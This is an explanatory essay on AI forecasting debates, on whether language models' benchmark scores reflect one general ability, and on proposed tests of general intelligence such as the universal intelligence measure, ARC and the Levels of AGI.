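Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at some tasks. A few lines of code can sort a million names faster than any clerk, and nobody concludes from this that one program will soon run the economy. He praised AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of this kind, but expected general intelligence to need many more, combined in complicated ways. Most real software already combines tools this way, and its engineers spend much of their effort managing the complexity. One more tool was therefore little evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

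Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on one point. Hanson treats all simple tools alike in his reply, but AlphaGo Zero replaced a complicated system that contained a lot of human knowledge, and the same procedure soon learned chess and shogi. That is more surprising than a faster way to sort names. If such replacements kept happening on wider and wider tasks, they would be strong evidence against Hanson's view.

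But the speed was partly due to the choice of Go. The policy network in the original AlphaGo had practised on more than a million games against itself, which would take a person about 900 years at three games a day. A computer can do this because only its processors limit how fast it can play a game. Testing a drug or a bridge takes the same time however fast the computer is. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and asked people who relied on it to write down their assumption that the world contains vital information that AI can't absorb quickly, and then to watch for evidence against it.

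Hanson also proposed his own test, saying the best evidence would be how complicated the strongest and broadest systems turned out to be. These arguably included the human brain and would eventually include artificial systems.

### How far off were the forecasts about Go?

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting that it would improve more slowly. Others had not foreseen it either. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or amateur rank, a year, and might beat the world champion in about a decade at that rate. The programmer Rémi Coulom made a similar guess the same year.

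Bostrom's forecast implies a gap of about ten ranks. By March 2016 the trend would have closed fewer than two of them, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that month. Allen and Greaves were right that a trend can stop holding, but this one broke because progress suddenly sped up. A better method was part of the reason, and Google's money probably also helped, since the earlier trend came from programs with much less funding.

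Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions, even about games, where everyone agrees on what winning means. Experts underestimated AI at Go, but when Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, he was about three decades too early. The error about Go is more a reason to give a wider range of dates for superintelligence, including earlier ones, than to make every forecast earlier or pick a particular earlier date.

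### The machines that followed

None of these people was arguing about a machine like GPT-3, which appeared in 2020. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing. Predicting the next line of a recipe, a court judgment or a computer program requires different knowledge, so training on this one narrow task rewards the model for learning a little of each. The writing already contained examples of thousands of tasks, so developers did not have to build a system for each one.

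Kurzweil deserves credit for saying in 2013 that mastering language would be unusually valuable because it gives access to everything else people have written. But he was wrong about the machine, because language models were not developed from Watson's pipeline of search engines and scoring programs. He also thought that studying the brain would supply the design for intelligent software, but developers built language models without waiting for neuroscientists to explain how people think.

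This is a bigger problem for Allen and Greaves, who thought that such an understanding had to come first. Their tightrope example is now easy for language models. It resembles the Winograd questions, on which GPT-3 scored 88.3% without special training. Readers who expected human-level AI soon after a machine could make such inferences may have been too hopeful, since GPT-3's result is six years old and experts still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. On Kurzweil's own test, a language model can list the themes of *A Tale of Two Cities*, but its training data probably included many school essays about them, so an unpublished novel would be a fairer test.

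AI systems are still brittle, although Allen's example is out of date. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the report of an expert panel, called existing systems "quite brittle" and pointed to attacks that lead them into errors. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, describes language models that solve advanced mathematics problems but sometimes fail elementary ones, or that answer a question correctly in one wording and struggle with it in another. These models are brittle in a different way from Watson, which could not attempt most tasks. A language model will attempt nearly anything, but it is hard to know when to trust it. The machine Goertzel predicted, one that makes no stupid mistakes, did not arrive by the time he expected.

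The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson is harder to judge. Yudkowsky was right that a fairly simple procedure could produce much wider abilities than Hanson expected from simple tools, and he later said that AI had generalised sooner and faster than even he had argued. Whether the result passes Hanson's test depends on what counts as complexity. The training procedure is short compared with the model's range of abilities, but the trained network contains billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Hanson was thinking of complexity that engineers have to manage, and training has automated much of that work, so the result favours Yudkowsky.

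Hanson's view held up better on the importance of human knowledge and on whether one laboratory would outpace the rest of the world. AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge of Go strategy, but language models depend on an enormous stock of human writing, which is very close to the "cultural accumulation" that Hanson emphasised. No single laboratory has pulled far ahead of everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build powerful language models, and they rely on chips from companies such as Nvidia and on the writing of millions of people.

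Someone who used AlphaGo Zero as a guide in 2017 would therefore have been right to expect fast progress, but wrong to expect that progress over the next few years to come from machines that practise alone, without human examples. Reinforcement learning did become important for language models, but only after they had learned from human text.

### Forecasts in 2026

People haven't converged on a date since then. As of late 2026, they disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Greg Brockman believes it has, and Elon Musk says the same of superintelligence, while others dispute both claims. Vinge's range ends in four years, and Kurzweil's date is 19 years away. Hanson's estimate of centuries is at the other extreme, but he based it on past rates of progress and made it before his 2017 reply to Yudkowsky. An estimate made with that method today would need to include the progress since.

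Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. Hanson meant a machine with skills as broad as those of the whole economy. A forecaster who means a system that can do most office work could expect all the same events as Hanson and still give a date decades earlier.

In July 2026 the University of Sydney article argued that we are not in a singularity because a language model's parameters are fixed once its developers have trained it, so it can't make itself smarter. That is true of an individual model, but it does not rule out the process Good described. In Chalmers's definition each generation creates the next, and a model with fixed parameters can still write code and suggest experiments for its successor. To find out whether this is leading to an intelligence explosion, researchers would have to measure how much each new model shortens the work of building the next.

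## Do high scores on many tests show one general ability?

Deep Blue could take only one test, but a language model can take hundreds, because people can put almost any exam question to it as text. When Google released its Gemini 3 model, the announcement listed nineteen varied benchmarks on which it had the best score so far, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.)

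Scores like these show that the machine has learned more than one game, but they don't show why it does well. Google might have improved one general ability that helps with all nineteen benchmarks, or it might have worked on each kind of task separately. Psychologists have argued about a similar question for more than a century, because people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others.

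### What a general factor is

Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores go together, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Between mental tests taken by people, it averages about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman suggested that a single quantity, the general factor, lay behind the pattern. In the simplest version, every test follows this model:

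score = loading × factor + remainder

Each test-taker has one value of the factor, and each test has its own loading, which is how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The remainder is everything else that affects a score, such as special knowledge and luck. Both the scores and the factor are measured in standard deviations from the average.

Suppose an arithmetic test has a loading of 0.9 and a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8. If the remainders are unrelated, the two tests should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance (a measure of how much scores differ between test-takers) in arithmetic and 0.8² = 64% in vocabulary. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance across a whole set of mental tests.

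The general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, not how good any of them is. Suppose twenty people are beginners at chess, French and the piano, and those who are slightly better at one are also slightly better at the others. Their scores would show a strong general factor, even though none of them is good at any of the three. Likewise, a strong factor among language models means that a model that scores higher than others on one test usually does so on other tests too, but not that any model has the full range of human abilities.

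### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed early language models such as GPT-3 and found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) each found one strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even more dominant one.

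| | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for one factor |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different statistical methods and because a small set of similar tests tends to give a higher figure. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that the results conflict because the data don't meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as tests varied enough to cover most of the relevant abilities.

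The choice of tests explains at least part of the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues included tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text, which Ilić and Gignac did not. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which helps explain why the two came out as separate factors. The three factors were also correlated, by 0.22 to 0.51. Burnell and colleagues admit that their analysis fitted the data rather poorly.

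Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models but discarded most, largely because many were near-copies of others. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, well above the human figure. Even so, a single factor fitted the scores poorly, and the fit became acceptable only after they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and some links between very similar tests. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and also favoured a general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark. The evidence therefore supports a strong general factor in these scores, but not the claim that it alone explains them.

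### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together, summarising them in one number is reasonable. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that combines scores from 41 benchmarks in this way. The index must also account for saturation, which occurs when the best models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. Researchers then switch to a harder benchmark, so two models released years apart may never have taken the same test.

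Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the solution, which comes from school exams. Every model has an ability, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, the curve gives:

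| Ability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 5% |
| 145 | 50% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 160 | 95% |
| 170 | 99% |

Moving from 150 to 160 adds 22 percentage points, but moving from 160 to 170 adds only 4, because the benchmark is nearly saturated.

A newer benchmark can take over at that point. Suppose it has the same slope and the model with ability 150 scores 27% on it. The formula puts the new benchmark's difficulty at 155. If a later model scores 73% on the new benchmark, the formula gives it an ability of 160, even if it was never tested on the old one. We can also predict that this model would score about 95% on the old benchmark, and test it to check. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a margin of uncertainty, and sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

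The index is useful for comparing models and seeing whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test and warns that a value means nothing by itself. A model at 150 is not 15% more intelligent than one at 130, since Epoch AI could have chosen any two numbers for its reference models.

The index also can't show that there is only one ability, because its formula assumes there is. Under this formula, a model with a higher ability must have a higher expected score on every benchmark. If one model is reliably better at mathematics and another at operating a computer, no pair of index values can describe both facts. The index still gives each model a number, but the numbers don't show that the models are better at different things.

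### Why the scores might rise together

Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because both increase with age. The correlation would mostly disappear in a class of ten-year-olds. Language models' scores on different tests could be correlated for a similar reason, since newer and larger models tend to do better on almost everything.

Epoch AI measured a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks but cautions that a wide range of release dates can inflate such correlations. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on nearly any pair of tests. Krakauer therefore removed the part of each score that the model's release date would predict. The general factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which is still very high, though the sample was only 19 models.

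Model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training), may also explain why scores on different tests correlate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, took scores on 19 tasks and subtracted what each model's size would predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, close to the usual figure for people. In a statistical model that accounted for size, two large factors replaced the single dominant one. But almost the same two factors appeared when Kearns rescaled the scores without accounting for size, so this is weak evidence that the dominant factor was size.

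Even if model size explained the whole correlation, the scores could still be evidence of general ability. If enlarging a language model makes it better at law, arithmetic and history, one change improves many abilities, which is roughly what people mean by general progress. A larger AlphaGo network might have played better Go, but it would not have learned any law. A correlation explained by release date would be weaker evidence, because newer models also benefit from more money and more training on particular tasks.

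Training may be the best alternative to one general ability as an explanation for high scores on many tests. Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two possibilities, "deep" and "contingent", that would produce much the same scores. In the deep case, one underlying ability affects performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that improves it helps everywhere. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

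Epoch AI's data contain a hint of the contingent case. The main pattern accounted for about half the variance in scores, and a second, much weaker pattern was only borderline significant. Models that ranked high on the second pattern were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work, which apparently had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

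Krakauer found that the general factor accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The drop would fit with abilities becoming more separate, but the earlier figure comes from eight models and the later one from four, far too few to establish a trend.

Correlations between test scores may never be enough to show whether there is one general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor could appear even if no single ability caused it. If there were 100 independent skills and each test used 50 of them, chosen at random, any two tests would share about 25 skills, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. A statistician would then find a general factor even though the skills were all separate.

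A model with one general ability should do reasonably well on a new task, while a model with 100 separate skills will do so only if it happens to have the right ones.

### Leaked answers and doubtful tests

A model's training text may include benchmark questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. The model can then remember an answer without working it out. GPT-3's training text, for example, may have included the Winograd questions. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. Changing the names shouldn't affect the score of a model that can do the arithmetic.

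Kearns replies that we have many benchmarks, so errors in individual ones should tend to cancel out. This works for accidents that affect one benchmark at a time. Suppose a model has a true ability of 150 and takes four benchmarks like the one in the table above. If one has leaked and the model scores 95% on it instead of 73%, the ability estimated from that score is 160. A simple average across the four is then 152.5, a fairly small error. But if all four have leaked to the same extent, the average is 160, and using more benchmarks of the same kind won't help.

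Companies may publish only their best results, which creates a similar problem. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and using independent rankings, but it acknowledges in its FAQ that developers can still make their models look more capable than they are by training for particular benchmarks.

A clean, honestly reported benchmark can still be a poor measure of the ability it is meant to test (poor construct validity). Deborah Raji and others argued in 2021 that researchers should justify the link between a benchmark and that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to poorly supported scientific claims, and it offers a checklist for benchmark designers.

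Psychologists often check a test's validity by looking at which other tests it correlates with. Two mathematics tests should correlate highly with each other and less with tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming, was 0.68, almost as high as the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

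An enthusiast could say that a general ability would produce this pattern, and a sceptic could say that the benchmarks' labels don't mean much. Either way, a high score on a benchmark labelled "reasoning" is poor evidence of a separate ability to reason. Averaging many benchmarks gives a steadier measure of whatever they have in common, but it doesn't show what that is.

### Good at contracts, bad at chess?

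Two models can have the same average score and very different abilities. A model that scores 70% on each of four tests averages 70%, and so does one that scores 90% on three and 10% on the fourth. Someone who needs a model for the kind of task in the fourth test can't use the average to choose between them.

In 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, set up Game Arena, where general-purpose language models play each other. Eight models entered the opening chess event, and OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom reports that the chess ranking was based on at least 40 matches between each pair of models. The models received the game as text and had no chess program to help them or check their moves. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes an announcement of Game Arena, according to which such models played games "not very well" at the time.

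So a model that could pass difficult exams was poor at the game that Deep Blue had mastered in 1997. A person who had read as much about chess as these models would probably play a decent game. A language model could perhaps write a chess program that plays far better than the model itself, but models in the ranking could not use such help.

In early 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is lying. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in every ranking at the time. The Werewolf table in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* is from 22 January 2026, and newer models may well have overtaken them since.

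These standings are mild evidence for a general factor. Chess, poker and Werewolf require rather different skills, yet the same two models led at all three, and Gemini 3 Pro also led many ordinary benchmarks when it was released. But the rankings only compare language models with one another, so a model could come first at chess and still lose badly to a good human player.

A more serious weakness is that models struggle to improve with experience, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests this with a complicated board game. KataGo had a similar problem with its rings of stones, although it was superhuman at Go. A system can have broad abilities or great skill and still not learn from its mistakes as a person does.

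### From test scores to useful work

As Krakauer points out, the general factor in people strongly predicts education and job performance. It would interest far fewer researchers if it predicted only other test scores. To treat an AI index like an IQ score, we would want similar evidence that it predicts how models perform outside of tests.

Estimates of ability predict how models will do on other tests. Kearns estimated models' abilities from their scores on 18 tasks, then used those estimates to predict the stronger models' scores on a nineteenth. The average squared error was 1.2, compared with 3.6 for predictions based only on model size. Epoch AI reports in its FAQ that, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures that length as the time a skilled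 person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's tasks are closer to a job than quiz questions are, but they are still tests, with a clear goal and a way to score them. Epoch AI's second pattern also calls for caution. Two of the benchmarks with the most weight in it, The Agent Company (simulated office work) and OSWorld (using an ordinary computer), were not among the twelve that made up most of the main pattern. This could be an accident of the data, since few models may have taken these two tests. If it isn't, a general score may be least informative about the work employers particularly want done.

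Test scores can also be a poor guide to how much useful work a model can do. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It will finish only 36% of jobs correctly (0.95²⁰). If its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it will finish 82%. A gain of 4 points on a benchmark could therefore more than double the amount of good work, or make no difference if the job depends on something the benchmark leaves out, such as asking a colleague what she meant.

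Another difficulty is that people often choose to give a model questions it is bad at, as Vafa and colleagues' experiments suggest. The best check would be to give models with different scores to similar teams and measure how much usable work each team finishes.

### How much stronger is this than a game win?

High scores on many tests are much better evidence of general progress than a win at *Jeopardy!* or Go, because the same trained model takes all the tests. We would be unlikely to see such scores if only specialised engineering were advancing. Early language models trained to predict ordinary web text often beat programs built for particular language tasks.

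Forty good scores are less than forty times as convincing as one because they share causes, as the famous game wins may. One shared cause may be that rich companies train their models on every kind of task that benchmarks include. Such models could be extremely useful and still have trouble with a task nobody had thought of.

Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into the training data. If models with high general scores also did best on it, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what would count as unusual.

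## What would a fair test of general intelligence need to show?

Epoch AI's suggestion to use an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked relates to an old disagreement about what AI is. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Chollet contrasts this with John McCarthy's view, which another researcher paraphrased as making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Deep Blue's chess fits Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's, since chess was the one task IBM had prepared the machine for.

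People who design tests of general intelligence mostly agree with McCarthy, but they disagree with each other about which tasks to use, how to combine the results, and whether a machine should lose marks for needing a lot of practice.

### Every task at once

The most ambitious proposal, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to a machine's actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the machine is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, a guess of two is right in 64% of rounds and a guess of one in 32%, so an intelligent player will notice and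 switch to guessing two.

Their measure adds up a machine's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the machine can expect in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. With only two environments, the sum looks like this:

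| | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's result | Generalist's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple environment | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complex environment | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The specialist performs perfectly in the complex environment but gets less than a quarter of the generalist's total. Legg and Hutter say Deep Blue would do badly for this reason. It would score below a very basic program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn a little almost anywhere. They also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

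Simple environments get more weight for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Second, Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as intelligence tests already do. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and tests mark that as correct. A complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth.

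*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights have the strange consequence that a machine could be hopeless at everything people do for a living and lose almost none of its score. Nobody could describe running a hospital ward in 1,000 bits, for example, so that task's weight would be below 2^(−1000), or about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

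Another difficulty is that the scores depend on the choice of programming language. A language with chess built in as a single command could describe chess very briefly. If a change of language swapped the two complexities in the table, the specialist would score 0.25 and the generalist would still score 0.14. Legg and Hutter admitted that such a change can reverse a ranking. They expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple, but knew of no elegant way to remove the problem.

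Even with an agreed language, nobody can calculate the total, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness therefore worked on a way to estimate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter wrote with other Google DeepMind researchers, uses the measure only as a loose guide. According to the paper, we could limit the measure to tasks that interest people, but we would lose many of the mathematical results that make it attractive.

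The measure is useful mainly for explaining clearly why a champion can have little general intelligence. We can't use it to judge whether a particular machine has reached the human level, especially since Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score.

### Games that nobody has practised

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a test of general intelligence that researchers could run. A computer would generate games at random, choosing simple ones more often, and programs would play as many as time allowed. The paper also says that chess had not produced techniques for real-world problems, as people had once hoped. Success at hundreds of unfamiliar games would be stronger evidence of general intelligence than success at one game.

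Schaul and colleagues also objected that Legg and Hutter ignored time. Two programs that would choose the same moves get the same score, even if one would take forever to choose its first move. But scoring rules that include time are easy to get wrong. If a program's score is its reward divided by the time it uses, it can do well by making random moves extremely fast. If the score is its improvement, it can gain by losing its early games on purpose. Schaul and colleagues would give each program a fixed amount of time and let it practise without being scored. The program would decide when to stop practising, and only its average result after that would count.

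Researchers began holding similar contests in 2005, called general game playing competitions, in which each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before it had to play. Deep Blue could not have entered, and AlphaZero's training procedure would have been too slow, since it took hours to master a game. CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 using Monte Carlo tree search, the method that had recently improved Go programs.

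These contests were a much better test of generality than a match at one game. But the organisers supplied the rules in an exact logical language, which at first covered only games without chance or hidden information. A program could win every year even if it couldn't follow spoken instructions like those IBM had kept out of Watson's *Jeopardy!* match.

### Efficiency at learning

Chollet's proposal is to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. He says that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task itself consists of learning new skills across a broad range. Leaving out the technical details, his formula gives each task a value of this kind:

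efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" is how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised. It is close to zero if copying the practice examples is enough. "Prior knowledge" is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and "experience" is the relevant information it received while learning. The full formula also includes the skill the system reaches and how much each task matters, and averages the results over a chosen range of tasks.

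Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new card game with a difficulty of 100. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 1,990. If efficiency is difficulty divided by the sum of knowledge and experience, the first program's efficiency is 100 / 20 = 5 and the second's is 100 / 2,000 = 0.05. The first program learned 100 times as efficiently, although a match between them would end in a draw.

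Nobody knows these numbers for real systems. Chollet's formula is based on the same theory of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's measure, so it has the same calculation problem. It is also unclear how much of a language model's training text, or of a person's childhood, counts as relevant to a card game.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), largely avoids this by trying to keep prior knowledge and experience low for everyone. A task shows two or more pairs of coloured grids. Some rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An invented example might go like this:

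- In the first pair, a grey line runs along the bottom and a red square floats above it. In the second grid, the square rests on the line.
- In the next pair, the grey line runs down the left side, and a blue square moves left until it touches the line.
- The new grid has a grey line along the top and a green square below it.

The first pair alone would fit a rule that squares fall, but the next pair does not. The right answer is to move the green square up to the line. The task requires only basic ideas about objects, direction and contact. Chollet tried to limit the whole test to this kind of knowledge, which people have from birth or learn very early.

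Programs solved many of the tasks in the original 2019 test, now called ARC-AGI-1, by trying huge numbers of possible rules, which was not the ability Chollet wanted to measure. In 2025, ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks have the same format but often combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. The organisers tried the tasks on ordinary people to make sure people could solve them. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the still grids with small game-like environments. The test-taker has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. This test comes closest of the three to measuring how efficiently a system learns.

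In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), the psychologist Herbert Roitblat describes a way to pass ARC without much reasoning. A company could generate a vast number of possible grids and pay people to label the patterns and rules. A model trained on the results would only need to reproduce what those people had worked out. Hidden test tasks offer some protection, but they can still resemble the company's own. The later versions of ARC make this strategy harder but don't rule it out. And a system that passes all three versions has shown that it can learn a few kinds of puzzles, which is a small part of what people can learn.

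### Jobs and human abilities

Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 that would measure progress by the share of ordinary human jobs machines could do acceptably. Jobs are a useful measure because they matter to people and nobody designed them to suit computers. However, the share could also rise because engineers built a separate machine for each job. Nilsson wanted systems that could learn new jobs through education and training, and that ability is a better sign of general intelligence than the share of jobs machines can do.

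In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed "Levels of AGI", which separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the five levels of performance as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Each can apply to a narrow or a general system. AlphaGo was a narrow system at the virtuoso level. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a general system at the competent level, which they describe as the human median on most cognitive tasks.

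Under the 2023 proposal, a general system should be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't have to work in a particular way or have a body. It also doesn't have to be in use, because laws and safety concerns can prevent a capable system from being used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the proposal's division of systems into narrow and general, and suggested five levels of generality instead. Their objection seems right, since the proposal's two categories class both Watson, which could answer questions on thousands of subjects, and AlphaGo, which could only play Go, as narrow.

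"Median" is also vague until somebody specifies the comparison group. Most adults can't read music, so a machine that could name a few notes might beat the median adult and still be no use to an orchestra. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also notes that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or their benchmarks. The laboratory that wrote the levels also builds some of the systems people would judge by them.

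*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more specific follow-up from the same company, divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social understanding. It proposes testing each ability with several kinds of hidden task, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The machine would get ten scores, one for each ability, showing the percentage of those people it had beaten. A machine that scored below the median on even one ability would probably struggle with some real tasks that most people can do.

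Burnell and colleagues had planned a test but had not finished one. They found few good benchmarks for learning, attention, social understanding or awareness of one's own thinking. They say researchers still need to show how the ten abilities relate to performance at real work.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also produces a single score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Krakauer explains that its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of the abilities that human intelligence tests measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. Both models, since replaced by newer ones, had very uneven abilities and were particularly weak at long-term memory.

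The single figure can hide such a weakness. The definition gives ten abilities equal weight, so a system that was perfect at nine and had no lasting memory would score 90%. But an employee who remembered nothing from the previous day would be less than 90% as useful as her colleagues. Burnell and colleagues' profile would make the missing memory obvious.

Both proposals also borrow from human testing, which Legg and Hutter had warned about. A computer could be a collection of separate programs, each written for one type of test question, and tests designed for people don't account for that possibility.

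### The case against all benchmarks

Roitblat thinks no benchmark or set of benchmarks can establish general intelligence. One of his reasons is that a right answer doesn't show how the machine found it, just as an empty biscuit jar doesn't show who took the biscuits. He calls it a logical fallacy to conclude from a machine's success that it used general intelligence.

He illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the two missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't fit. Both get the right answer, but only the person's method works easily for a board of any size.

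Success on a test, like a game win, can be evidence without being proof. A tester could learn more by enlarging the board in Roitblat's example. On a board of 100 squares by 100, trying every arrangement is hopeless, but the argument about colours takes no longer than before. If the machine still solved the puzzle, the tester could tell without looking inside it that it was much less likely to have tried every arrangement. The tester would still need to disguise the puzzle or invent another, because the solution is widely available online.

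Roitblat also argues that benchmarks contain only questions with known answers, so they can't test the insights needed for problems that nobody has solved. This is true of ordinary benchmarks, but his further claim that current models could not solve such problems is now doubtful. Genewein and colleagues mention several mathematical results that AI systems produced or proposed in 2026, including a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. Some of these results may turn out to be wrong or to have depended heavily on human help, but mathematicians can check them without knowing the answers in advance.

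Roitblat's strongest point is that people often do the hard part before the machine begins. He describes a study that compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could use the model. The researchers spent considerable time improving the instructions they gave the model when it worked alone, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. The model's better result may therefore be partly due to the researchers' work. A good test also has to make it unlikely that such human preparation explains the result.

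### What a fair test requires

Neither the system nor its developers should have seen the tasks beforehand, because the system might remember the answers and the developers might do the difficult part themselves. Roitblat gives the example of Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two groups of six drawings and has to say what feature one group shares and the other lacks. A developer called Kharagorgiev turned this into a choice between two pictures and trained a network on a million images made from 24 basic shapes. The network did fairly well, but it had not solved the original problem of stating the feature.

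The organisers should also choose the range of tasks before they see any results. Otherwise, if a system succeeds in ten areas and fails in another ten, enthusiasts and sceptics can each cite accurate results that support their view. Fixing the range in advance would also make it obvious if someone later changed what the test required.

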